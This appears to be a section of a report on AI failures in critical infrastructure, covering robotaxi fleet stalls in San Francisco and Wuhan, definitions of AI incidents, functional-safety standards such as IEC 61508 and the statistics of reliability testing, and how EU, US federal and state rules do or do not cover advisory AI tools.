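### Robotaxis that stopped together

Self-driving cars are the most visible closed-loop AI in public transport. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis stalled at junctions and added to the congestion, and the company suspended service.

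Waymo said afterwards that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. A car sometimes sends a request to a remote employee to confirm its interpretation of the scene. The power cut caused a spike in these requests, so cars waited in the road for answers. The company said its cars still crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. It planned to give the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

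A safeguard that works on ordinary days can fail in a blackout. Suppose a fleet's remote staff can answer 300 requests an hour and normally receive 100, so no car waits long. If a blackout raises the number to 600, the queue grows by 300 every hour, and after one hour a new request waits about an hour for an answer. Each car may be behaving as its designers intended, but the fleet stops because the blackout makes every car request help from the same small group of people.

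The case also reverses the usual order of events, because an ordinary electrical failure came first and AI then made its effects on transport worse. A city that relies on these cars could find them blocking ambulances or repair crews during an emergency, when it most needs clear roads.

On the evening of March 31, 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in traffic in Wuhan, China. Press reports put the number at about 100 or more, and some passengers stayed inside for over an hour. Police said the preliminary cause was a system malfunction and reported no injuries.

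"System malfunction" could mean that the driving software made an error, that a central server failed, or that the cars lost their connection and stopped as a precaution. Only the first would clearly be an AI error. The simultaneous stop suggests a shared cause, since independent faults in 100 cars are unlikely to occur on the same evening, but any of the three could be that cause. Stopping may be the safest response to a lost connection on a quiet street but dangerous on a fast road.

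### What counts as an AI incident

The number of AI incidents depends heavily on the definition. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses a broad definition, in which an *AI incident* is an event where the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harms it lists are injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. An *AI hazard* is an event that could plausibly lead to such an incident.

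The words "use" and "indirectly" make the definition cover far more than errors. For example, *AI-Induced Power Fluctuations Damage Data Center Infrastructure*, an entry in the OECD's public incident monitor, describes how the power demand of AI computing rises and falls so sharply that batteries, generators and cooling units in data centres break or wear out early. The monitor classes this as an AI incident because the use of AI has led to property damage and disruption of infrastructure, even though every model involved may have given correct answers.

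AI also wrote the entry's summary and the reasons for its classification, and the OECD warns that information in the monitor does not represent its official views. The entry is still a reasonable application of the definition. Such entries are useful for learning all the ways AI can do harm, but anyone counting how often AI makes dangerous mistakes would have to remove them first.

If rushed patches for flaws found by AI did cause the bank outages, the outages would fit the OECD's definition, because the use of AI would have led indirectly to a disruption of banking. Most would still fall outside the narrower draft definition of a malfunction. Two analysts could therefore agree on everything that happened in November 2026 and still report different numbers of AI incidents.

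The AI Incident Database, a separate public collection, accepts alleged harms and near misses in which an AI system is implicated. This low threshold preserves early reports that investigators may later confirm, and it prevents a company from removing a case by denying it. But an allegation can stay in such a collection after the evidence no longer supports it. Someone who recorded the ground stop as a SMART incident on November 13 would have needed to change the entry within days.

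Both collections rely mainly on the press, so they favour failures that reporters can see. Reporters are likely to notice a hundred cars blocking a city's roads, but if a utility's demand model fails on a cold night and the utility buys expensive emergency power, the only trace may be a line in its accounts. A rise in recorded incidents could mean that AI is failing more often, that more people use it, or that journalists have become more interested in it. Calculating a failure rate would require the number of decisions AI systems made as well as the number that went wrong, and nobody publishes that for infrastructure.

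### The missing cases in power and water

The absence of a confirmed case in power, water or industrial control has several possible explanations, and they have different implications for the future.

Such accidents may be rare because operators use little AI where it could cause them. If so, a utility could learn little from the incident record about what will happen once models recommend line limits or adjust pumps.

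Limited autonomy could have a similar effect. If a dispatcher must approve each recommendation, the dispatcher catches some errors and is named in the accident report for those that get through. The robotaxis offer some support for this explanation. They are among the few AI systems that control equipment in public without a person approving each action, and they had mass failures in two cities within about four months. But cars on a street are also much easier to observe than a control room, which may account for part of the difference.

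A more reassuring possibility is that good safeguards, such as reserve power plants, protective relays and independent shutdown systems, turn most AI errors into extra costs. An operator that has seen its safeguards catch many errors has some reason to trust them with a new model, at least for the same kinds of error.

The remaining possibility is that AI has caused accidents that nobody has traced to it, which is plausible given the poor records Wilden described at most US utilities. If AI had caused 20 accidents, each with an independent 5% chance of being publicly connected to it, there would be about a 36% chance that none of them had been. The lack of recorded cases is therefore weak evidence that none happened.

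All these explanations probably contribute, but low exposure is likely to matter most for language models, because there is so little sign of them in control rooms. That explanation is less convincing for narrow forecasting models, which utilities have used for years. Those models must have made many bad forecasts, so good safeguards and poor reporting are more likely reasons in their case.

A regulator could learn which explanation is right by asking utilities about the errors that staff or equipment caught in time. Frequent catches would show that safeguards are a large part of why blackouts haven't occurred, and that a gap in them would be dangerous. Very few errors from heavily used models would be better evidence of reliability than the absence of blackouts. Many utilities may be unable to answer. They could start by recording what the model recommended, what data it had, and what the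 operator did next.

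## Whether existing safety rules catch AI faults

Existing safety rules are fairly good at keeping AI out of the equipment that must work in an emergency. They do much less about AI that advises a dispatcher, and most AI in infrastructure is advisory. For operators and their regulators to deal with accidents without outside help, the rules have to require operators to find AI faults before anyone gets hurt.

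### What functional safety demands

Functional safety is the engineering discipline that sets maximum failure rates for safety equipment and demonstrates that the equipment meets them. Its main standard is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission first published in 1998. Industries such as rail, nuclear power and chemicals have their own related standards.

*Functional Safety*, a Norwegian university course text (Lundteigen, 2026), explains that the standard deals with one safety function at a time, such as cutting off a boiler's fuel when the pressure passes a limit. Engineers estimate how dangerous the boiler would be without the function and decide how much of that risk the function must remove. They then give the function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4.

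| Level | Permitted chance of failure, if needed less than once a year | Permitted rate of dangerous failures, if needed more often or all the time |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | One in 1 million to one in 100,000 hours |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | One in 10 million to one in 1 million hours |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | One in 100 million to one in 10 million hours |
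| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | One in 1 billion to one in 100 million hours |

These rates leave out some kinds of failure, especially design mistakes. Each level therefore also sets requirements for how engineers build, test and maintain the function, which get stricter as the level rises. For software, the standard recommends certified tools and programming languages that avoid hard-to-check features.

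Lundteigen gives four reasons why a learned model fits existing safety rules badly. Its specification is only implicit in the training data. Engineers can't review its code for design faults as they would with ordinary software. It is too complex to understand and verify fully. It may also behave unexpectedly if the training data was incomplete. In the ice storm, for example, nobody had written down what the model should do when a reading stayed the same for hours, so no reviewer could have noticed that the instruction was missing.

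According to Lundteigen, the current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, does not permit AI. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from the chipmaker Analog Devices, gives a milder interpretation, in which AI is not recommended above SIL 1 and is neither recommended nor discouraged at SIL 1. The entry in the standard concerns AI that corrects faults, and "not recommended" means that an engineer who uses the technique has to justify it. The two interpretations probably lead to the same result in practice, because few certifiers would accept the justification.

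Engineers had similar doubts in the 1980s, when programmable controllers began to replace electrical relays in safety systems. Software was less transparent than wiring, its faults could stay hidden for a long time, and a small change could introduce new ones. The industry eventually agreed on how to use software safely, which relied on writing an exact specification and checking the program against it. This precedent suggests that standards for AI will come too, although a learned model has no exact specification to be checked against.

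### The next edition of the standard

International standards bodies have started to address AI in functional safety. The ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) notes that mature safety standards do not deal with AI and that some forbid it. The report covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions for equipment that AI controls, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions.

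It also sorts AI technology into classes. Engineers can show that class I technology meets the existing standards, for instance because a model follows a well-understood physical relationship. Class II technology can't meet them directly, but additional methods can compensate. No known set of methods is sufficient for class III.

The draft third edition of IEC 61508 uses these classes. According to *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, a page on the draft from BSI, Britain's standards body, the new edition will apply to class I software, and to class II only together with a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. A general-purpose language model would have difficulty qualifying for either class today.

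The 61508 Association expects the third edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). The companion specification may take longer. Its third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, was still a committee draft when the comment period closed on April 11, 2026. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, a commentary on the technical report, Ladkin (2024) calls it an open question how engineers can verify machine learning in safety-critical systems.

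Railways are moving even more cautiously. A draft amendment to Europe's standard for railway software, *Railway Applications*, would acknowledge AI's potential only in areas that are not critical to safety.

### Thirty million hours without a failure

A developer might hope to avoid these difficulties by testing a model for long enough. Suppose a system fails dangerously at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for N hours without a dangerous failure is:

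e^(−λN)

If the failure rate λ is 3/N per hour, the chance of running N hours without a failure is e^(−3), or about 5%. After N hours without a failure, engineers can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/N per hour.

Showing that the dangerous failure rate is below one in 10 million hours, the upper limit for SIL 3, requires about 30 million failure-free hours. That would take one unit about 3,400 years, or a thousand identical units about three and a half years. A single dangerous failure would raise the requirement to about 47 million hours. As with tests of single recommendations, the hours also have to include the dangerous conditions.

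Aviation has a stricter limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, set by the US Federal Aviation Administration. Campos and colleagues point out that this equals one in 114,155 years of flying by a single aircraft. By the same formula, a test of this limit would need about 3 billion flight hours. Aircraft makers can't run such a test, so they rely on analysis of the design, tests of the parts and evidence of how engineers wrote the software. Conventional safety software doesn't run for 30 million hours before use either, but it has this other evidence, which a learned model lacks.

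Some comparable evidence is becoming available for AI. One example is the set of mathematical upper limits that Giraud and colleagues proved for small grid networks, which apply within the range of conditions they cover. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) describes AMLAS, a method that guides developers in building an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a component is safe for a particular use. Such an argument is of little use unless it accounts for the whole system and its surroundings, so a developer can't complete it without the operator.

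### Keeping AI outside the safety function

The usual approach is to let AI run ordinary controls, such as a boiler's, and leave the safety function to a simple, independent cut-off device, like the shutdown systems in process plants.

This makes the testing manageable. IEC 61508 does not let engineers assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours. Showing that an AI controller is this reliable takes about 300,000 failure-free hours, which can be accumulated across 100 boilers in about four months. If the cut-off device must work at least 99 times in 100, about 300 successful trials would show that it does with the same confidence. If the controller and the device fail independently, they fail together about once in 10 million hours. Demonstrating that rate for a controller without a cut-off device would take 3,400 years on one boiler.

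Cars can use the same arrangement. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) pairs a hard-to-verify AI component with a verified safe state and a simpler monitor that engineers can check formally. The monitor can meet a lower safety level than the function the AI performs.

But the arrangement only works if a simple device can detect the danger, as it can when a boiler exceeds its pressure limit. Whether 1,200 megawatts is too much for three power lines depends on what would happen if one of them failed, which a relay on one line can't determine. The grid's closest equivalent to such a device is contingency analysis, which is complex software that needs good data.

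*AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), an industry briefing, proposes barring generative AI from controlling high-consequence systems on its own. A person, whom the briefing calls the "command broker", would make the final decision. The working group that wrote it had support from the International Society of Automation and members from control-system makers such as ABB, Honeywell and Schneider Electric.

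The group distinguishes generative AI, whose answers vary, from machine learning that can be deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. Determinism makes a system easier to test, but a deterministic model can still be wrong every time. The safeguard that failed in the ice storm was a command broker.

The briefing describes a better precedent from the 1990s, when engineers upgrading nuclear plants found that the new digital controls contained too much code to verify completely. For some extremely high-impact systems, they wrapped the controls in a simple logic device that they could test fully.

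### Who has to follow which rules

Outside the safety function, an operator's duties depend on the country, the sector and sometimes the state.

| Rule | Who must act | Position in December 2026 | Does it cover the ice-storm model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Companies that supply the AI system, and operators that use it | Postponed to December 2, 2027 | Only if the model is a "safety component" |
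| US grid reliability standards | Grid owners and operators | In force | Yes, through its effect on the grid |
| US nuclear safety rules | Nuclear plant operators | In force, under revision | No |
| CISA's guidance on AI in OT | Nobody, because it is voluntary | Published in December 2025 | Yes, as advice |
| California's SB 833 | State agencies | Stopped in committee | Not at a private utility |
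| Montana's Right to Compute Act | Operators whose facilities AI controls | In force | Doubtful, because it only gave advice |

### Europe's high-risk duties

The AI Act's duties are the most detailed. The Act classes an AI system as high-risk if its supplier (the "provider") intends it as a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable data, build in logging and human oversight, and achieve appropriate accuracy and robustness. Providers of these infrastructure systems check their own compliance. Operators must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

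How much this covers depends on what counts as a "safety component". As adopted in 2024, the Act includes any component whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. But a recital describes a narrower category of systems that directly protect infrastructure without being necessary for it to work, such as those that monitor water pressure. The ice-storm model fits the broad definition because its failure killed people, but it fits the recital poorly because its task was to route power.

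A utility that puts a general-purpose AI system to a high-risk use becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. The original developer must then cooperate and supply the necessary information, unless it clearly ruled out high-risk uses. Although the developer knows the model best, it could avoid much of this duty with a sentence in its terms of service.

The duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment moved the date to December 2, 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). Systems already on the market by then will come under the duties only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030. A private utility could therefore buy a model in 2027 and run it for years without the duties applying.

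Providers of high-risk systems must also report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, but within two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. An operator that identifies such an incident must tell the provider and the authorities. This reporting duty depends on the high-risk label, so it will have little effect on infrastructure until the label applies.

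In *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022), researchers hoped the Act would allow AI into industries whose standards had forbidden it, and so benefit clean energy. That could still happen, but the Act does not replace IEC 61508, so operators that follow the standard will still have to meet its requirements.

### American grid and nuclear rules

US grid rules apply no matter what software a utility uses, because they concern the condition of the grid. Congress made reliability standards mandatory after the 2003 blackout. NERC writes them, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them, and penalties can exceed $1 million a day for each violation.

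Several of these standards are directly relevant to the ice storm. Transmission operators must assess at least every 30 minutes how losing important equipment would affect the grid. They must have criteria for judging the quality of real-time data and must show control room staff when data is doubtful. They must also have a monitor that warns staff if the alarm system fails. FirstEnergy lacked such a monitor in 2003.

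A utility that applied these standards well could have caught the frozen readings, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's trust in old engineering methods. But each utility chooses its own criteria for data quality, and a check for missing or impossible values would accept a reading stuck at a plausible number.

NERC's cybersecurity standards also require utilities to control changes to important software. They apply to systems whose failure could affect the grid within 15 minutes, which usually excludes models that forecast the next day's demand. The required checks mostly cover security settings, so a new version of a model could pass them all and still produce worse recommendations.

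*AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* notes that sector regulations typically bind owners and operators but not their suppliers. Only a few US infrastructure sectors have a regulator that sets such rules. The briefing proposes that regulators restrict AI that affects grid balancing and coordination, and assess other uses case by case. It also warns that the lack of regulatory guidance makes companies hesitate to invest, so clearer rules might speed up AI adoption as well as make it safer.

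The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is stricter. The system that shuts down a reactor must be separate from the ordinary controls, so that a failure in the controls can't disable it. An operator also needs the NRC's approval before making a change that would noticeably raise the chance of a safety-related malfunction or make a new kind of malfunction possible. Adding AI to the shutdown system would almost certainly need approval, while an AI tool for scheduling maintenance might not. The NRC has been rewriting its regulations since a presidential order in 2025, so the details may change.

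The study behind *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), from Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, was meant to advise on whether existing rules suited AI. One use it covered was an advisory tool that alerts an operator when safety systems may be under stress.

### The 2025 guidance on operational technology

The most specific official advice on AI errors is the December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partner agencies. The agencies conclude that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because it may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information.

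The guidance is less strict about other decisions. Operators should limit how much AI actively controls equipment without a person involved, and they should be able to return every process that uses AI to conventional automation or manual control. They should decide in advance how poor the AI's output must be before they switch back, and train staff to check that output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses. In the ice storm, a dispatcher could have asked a field crew to look at the lines.

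CISA also wants operators to compare a system's false alarms with how often real problems occur. Suppose a model watches 1,000 generators, of which two will fail next month. It flags 90% of failing generators and 2% of healthy ones. It will produce about 22 warnings, and only about two will be right. A maintenance team that checks ten healthy generators for every faulty one may soon stop taking the warnings seriously, although the model's accuracy looks high.

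Some of the advice would help with the gap between operators and developers. It calls for operators to negotiate contracts that describe a product's AI features and let the operator switch them off, and for vendors to disclose any indication that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. If a vendor learned from one utility that its model misread frozen sensors, disclosing this would warn other utilities before winter.

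The guidance states that all actions taken under it are voluntary. It also acknowledges that international AI standards are mainly designed for office IT and that AI may not meet the safety standards infrastructure requires. An operator that wants to follow the guidance therefore has few detailed technical standards to work from.

### Laws aimed directly at the problem

California came closest to requiring reports of AI failures in infrastructure. State senator Jerry McNerney's SB 833 began as a statement of intent to prohibit AI from making or carrying out plans on critical infrastructure. CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025) reproduces a later version that defined an "AI adverse event" very broadly. The definition included a death, a disruption of more than an hour, any failure that needed manual intervention to prevent harm, and any failure that could reasonably have led to mass casualties.

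Under that version, any entity whose conduct could materially affect the safety or operation of infrastructure would have had to report:

- an urgent and continuing threat to public health or safety within four hours;
- a death or serious injury within 24 hours;
- a significant disruption or data breach within 72 hours;
- any other adverse event within 14 days.

The reports would have gone to California's Office of Emergency Services, which also receives frontier developers' incident reports under SB 53, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*. The office could then have compared a utility's account of a failure with the developer's. The penalty for a late report would have been weak, at no more than $500 a week.

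Legislators removed the reporting duty in July 2025. The remaining bill covered only state agencies that run or oversee critical infrastructure (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 833*, 2025). A person at each agency would have had to monitor the AI in real time and approve every action in advance. If this approval would have substantially disrupted the system, the agency could have reviewed the AI's actions periodically instead. Fast controllers would have needed that exception, but it would also have let agencies skip advance approval for the systems that people are least able to stop.

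The bill passed the Senate by 37 votes to 0 and an Assembly committee by 15 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB833* (2025). It then went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which examines what bills would cost. The committee held it on August 13, 2026, six weeks after the proposed deadline for agencies to comply, and the two-year session has since ended.

Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 mainly protects the use of computers from government restrictions. It allows the state to limit lawful private computing only where demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Under its section on infrastructure, an operator that lets a critical AI system wholly or partly control a facility must write a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognised framework, such as the one from NIST, the US standards institute.

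The operator has to write this policy after deploying the system, so the law does not require the operator to find faults before the AI is in use. A plan prepared under federal requirements also counts as the policy. The law therefore adds most in sectors where federal rules require little, and even there it does not require the AI to pass a test.

NIST is working on a critical infrastructure "profile" of its AI Risk Management Framework, which would adapt the framework's general advice to that setting. Following the profile would be voluntary, but it could gain some legal weight in Montana, where a court might ask whether an operator had reasonably considered it when writing its policy. If NIST recommended in the profile that utilities test their models on stuck sensors, a utility that had never done so would find its policy harder to defend.

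### What falls between the rules

Advisory tools are the largest gap, because they are usually not part of certified safety functions. IEC 61508 does not cover a function that needs less reliability than SIL 1. Under its draft third edition, a person can be part of a safety system, but BSI notes that the draft does not cover the human factors in detail.

An advisory tool can also weaken a safeguard that engineers have already included in their risk calculations. Process engineers often assume that a trained operator will respond correctly to an alarm nine times out of ten. If the operator reads an AI summary of the alarms instead, that rate may be too high, because people can overlook problems that an automated aid fails to flag. A plant could install the tool without anyone revising the calculation, because no certified equipment has changed.

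Updates by the developer create another gap. Lundteigen says engineers may have to revisit their original risk analysis even for a new alarm limit in a certified safety system. But a general-purpose model can change without the operator knowing. ISO/IEC warns that a model that keeps changing moves away from the behaviour engineers tested. *Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review of cloud-based control, finds that nobody has yet worked out how updates and fallback modes fit into safety integrity levels.

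Frequent updates also make the testing problem worse. Suppose 1,000 sites use the same AI controller, and the developer replaces it every six months. Each version collects about 4.4 million hours of use. Even if a version never fails dangerously in that time, engineers can conclude only that its dangerous failure rate is below about one in 1.5 million hours, which is nearly seven times the upper limit for SIL 3. Engineers could show that a version met the limit if it ran for four years without a dangerous failure, but customers would wait longer for corrections to other faults.

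Most rules also do not cover near misses. The EU's duty to report incidents applies only once harm has occurred. A large US utility must report an uncontrolled loss of at least 300 megawatts of customer demand that lasts 15 minutes or more, so it does not have to report bad advice that a dispatcher rejected. Nuclear plants are a partial exception, because they must report conditions that could have prevented a safety function from working. NERC also runs a voluntary programme in which utilities analyse smaller events and share the lessons.

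A dispatcher at one utility might notice that the sensors have frozen and ignore the model's recommendation, so that no customer loses power. In most sectors, neither the utility nor the developer would have to tell anyone, and another utility could receive the same recommendation soon afterward. CISA has asked vendors to disclose signs of improper advice, but that would help only if the utility had told its vendor, which no general rule requires.
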